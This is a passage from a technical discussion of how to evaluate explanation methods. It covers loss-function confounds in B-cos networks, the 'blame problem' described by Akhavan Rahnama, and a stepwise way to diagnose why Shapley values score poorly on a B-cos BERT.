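This complicates comparisons between B-cos networks and ordinary ones, because B-cos networks usually train with binary cross-entropy and ordinary classifiers with cross-entropy. Post-hoc methods may do better on B-cos networks partly because of the loss rather than the architecture. The effect of the loss also depends on the measure. When Wang and colleagues trained their B-cos BERT for hate speech with ordinary cross-entropy, the built-in explanation's score on the text pointing game rose from 78% to 79%, but masking its top-ranked words reduced the predicted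 probability by an average of 49 points instead of 60.

Not every improvement carries over between architectures. Input×Gradient and Grad-CAM benefited consistently from binary cross-entropy only on B-cos networks. For Input×Gradient, Gairola and colleagues point to "shattered gradients": the gradients of an ordinary deep network can vary erratically between similar inputs. Testing Input×Gradient on a B-cos network would therefore overstate how well it works on other networks.

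### Is the method, the model or the test at fault?

Akhavan Rahnama (2023), who led the study that tested LIME and SHAP on logistic regression, calls the difficulty of interpreting such failures the blame problem. It arises when an explanation scores badly and the tester can't tell whether the explanation method or the model is responsible. In *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, he argues that only references taken from interpretable models avoid the problem.

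One of his examples is stability tests, which add a little noise to an input and penalise a method if its explanation changes a lot. Near a decision boundary, the noise may change the model's output abruptly, so a faithful explanation has to change too and scores poorly. Controlled-data checks can also penalise faithful explanations, since a model may never have learned the features that the designer intended. Other tests scramble a network's weights and check that the explanation changes, but scrambling may not remove what the network had learned.

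With an interpretable model, the reference comes from the model itself, so a mismatch can't come from the model learning something unexpected. It can still come from an error in the test, which Akhavan Rahnama overlooks when he concludes that the tester can blame the explanation. Examples of such errors include his uncentred reference for logistic regression and the coding error behind ProtoPNet's low score on FunnyBirds.

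He also accepts that a method's success on interpretable models doesn't establish its accuracy on black boxes, which the methods were built to explain. The B-cos language models show that a method's failure on an interpretable model is no easier to generalise, even when the method itself clearly caused its poor score there.

A tester can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. For Shapley sampling on the B-cos BERT, the tester could first increase the number of samples, then try replacing hidden words with something other than the placeholder. Texts of ten words have only 1,024 masked versions, few enough to compute exact Shapley values for each choice of replacement. If the exact values scored well, the cause would be the sampling. If they scored badly with one replacement and well with another, the cause would be the baseline. If they scored badly with every replacement,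 the likely explanation would be that Shapley values on this model measure something different from what the pointing game tests.
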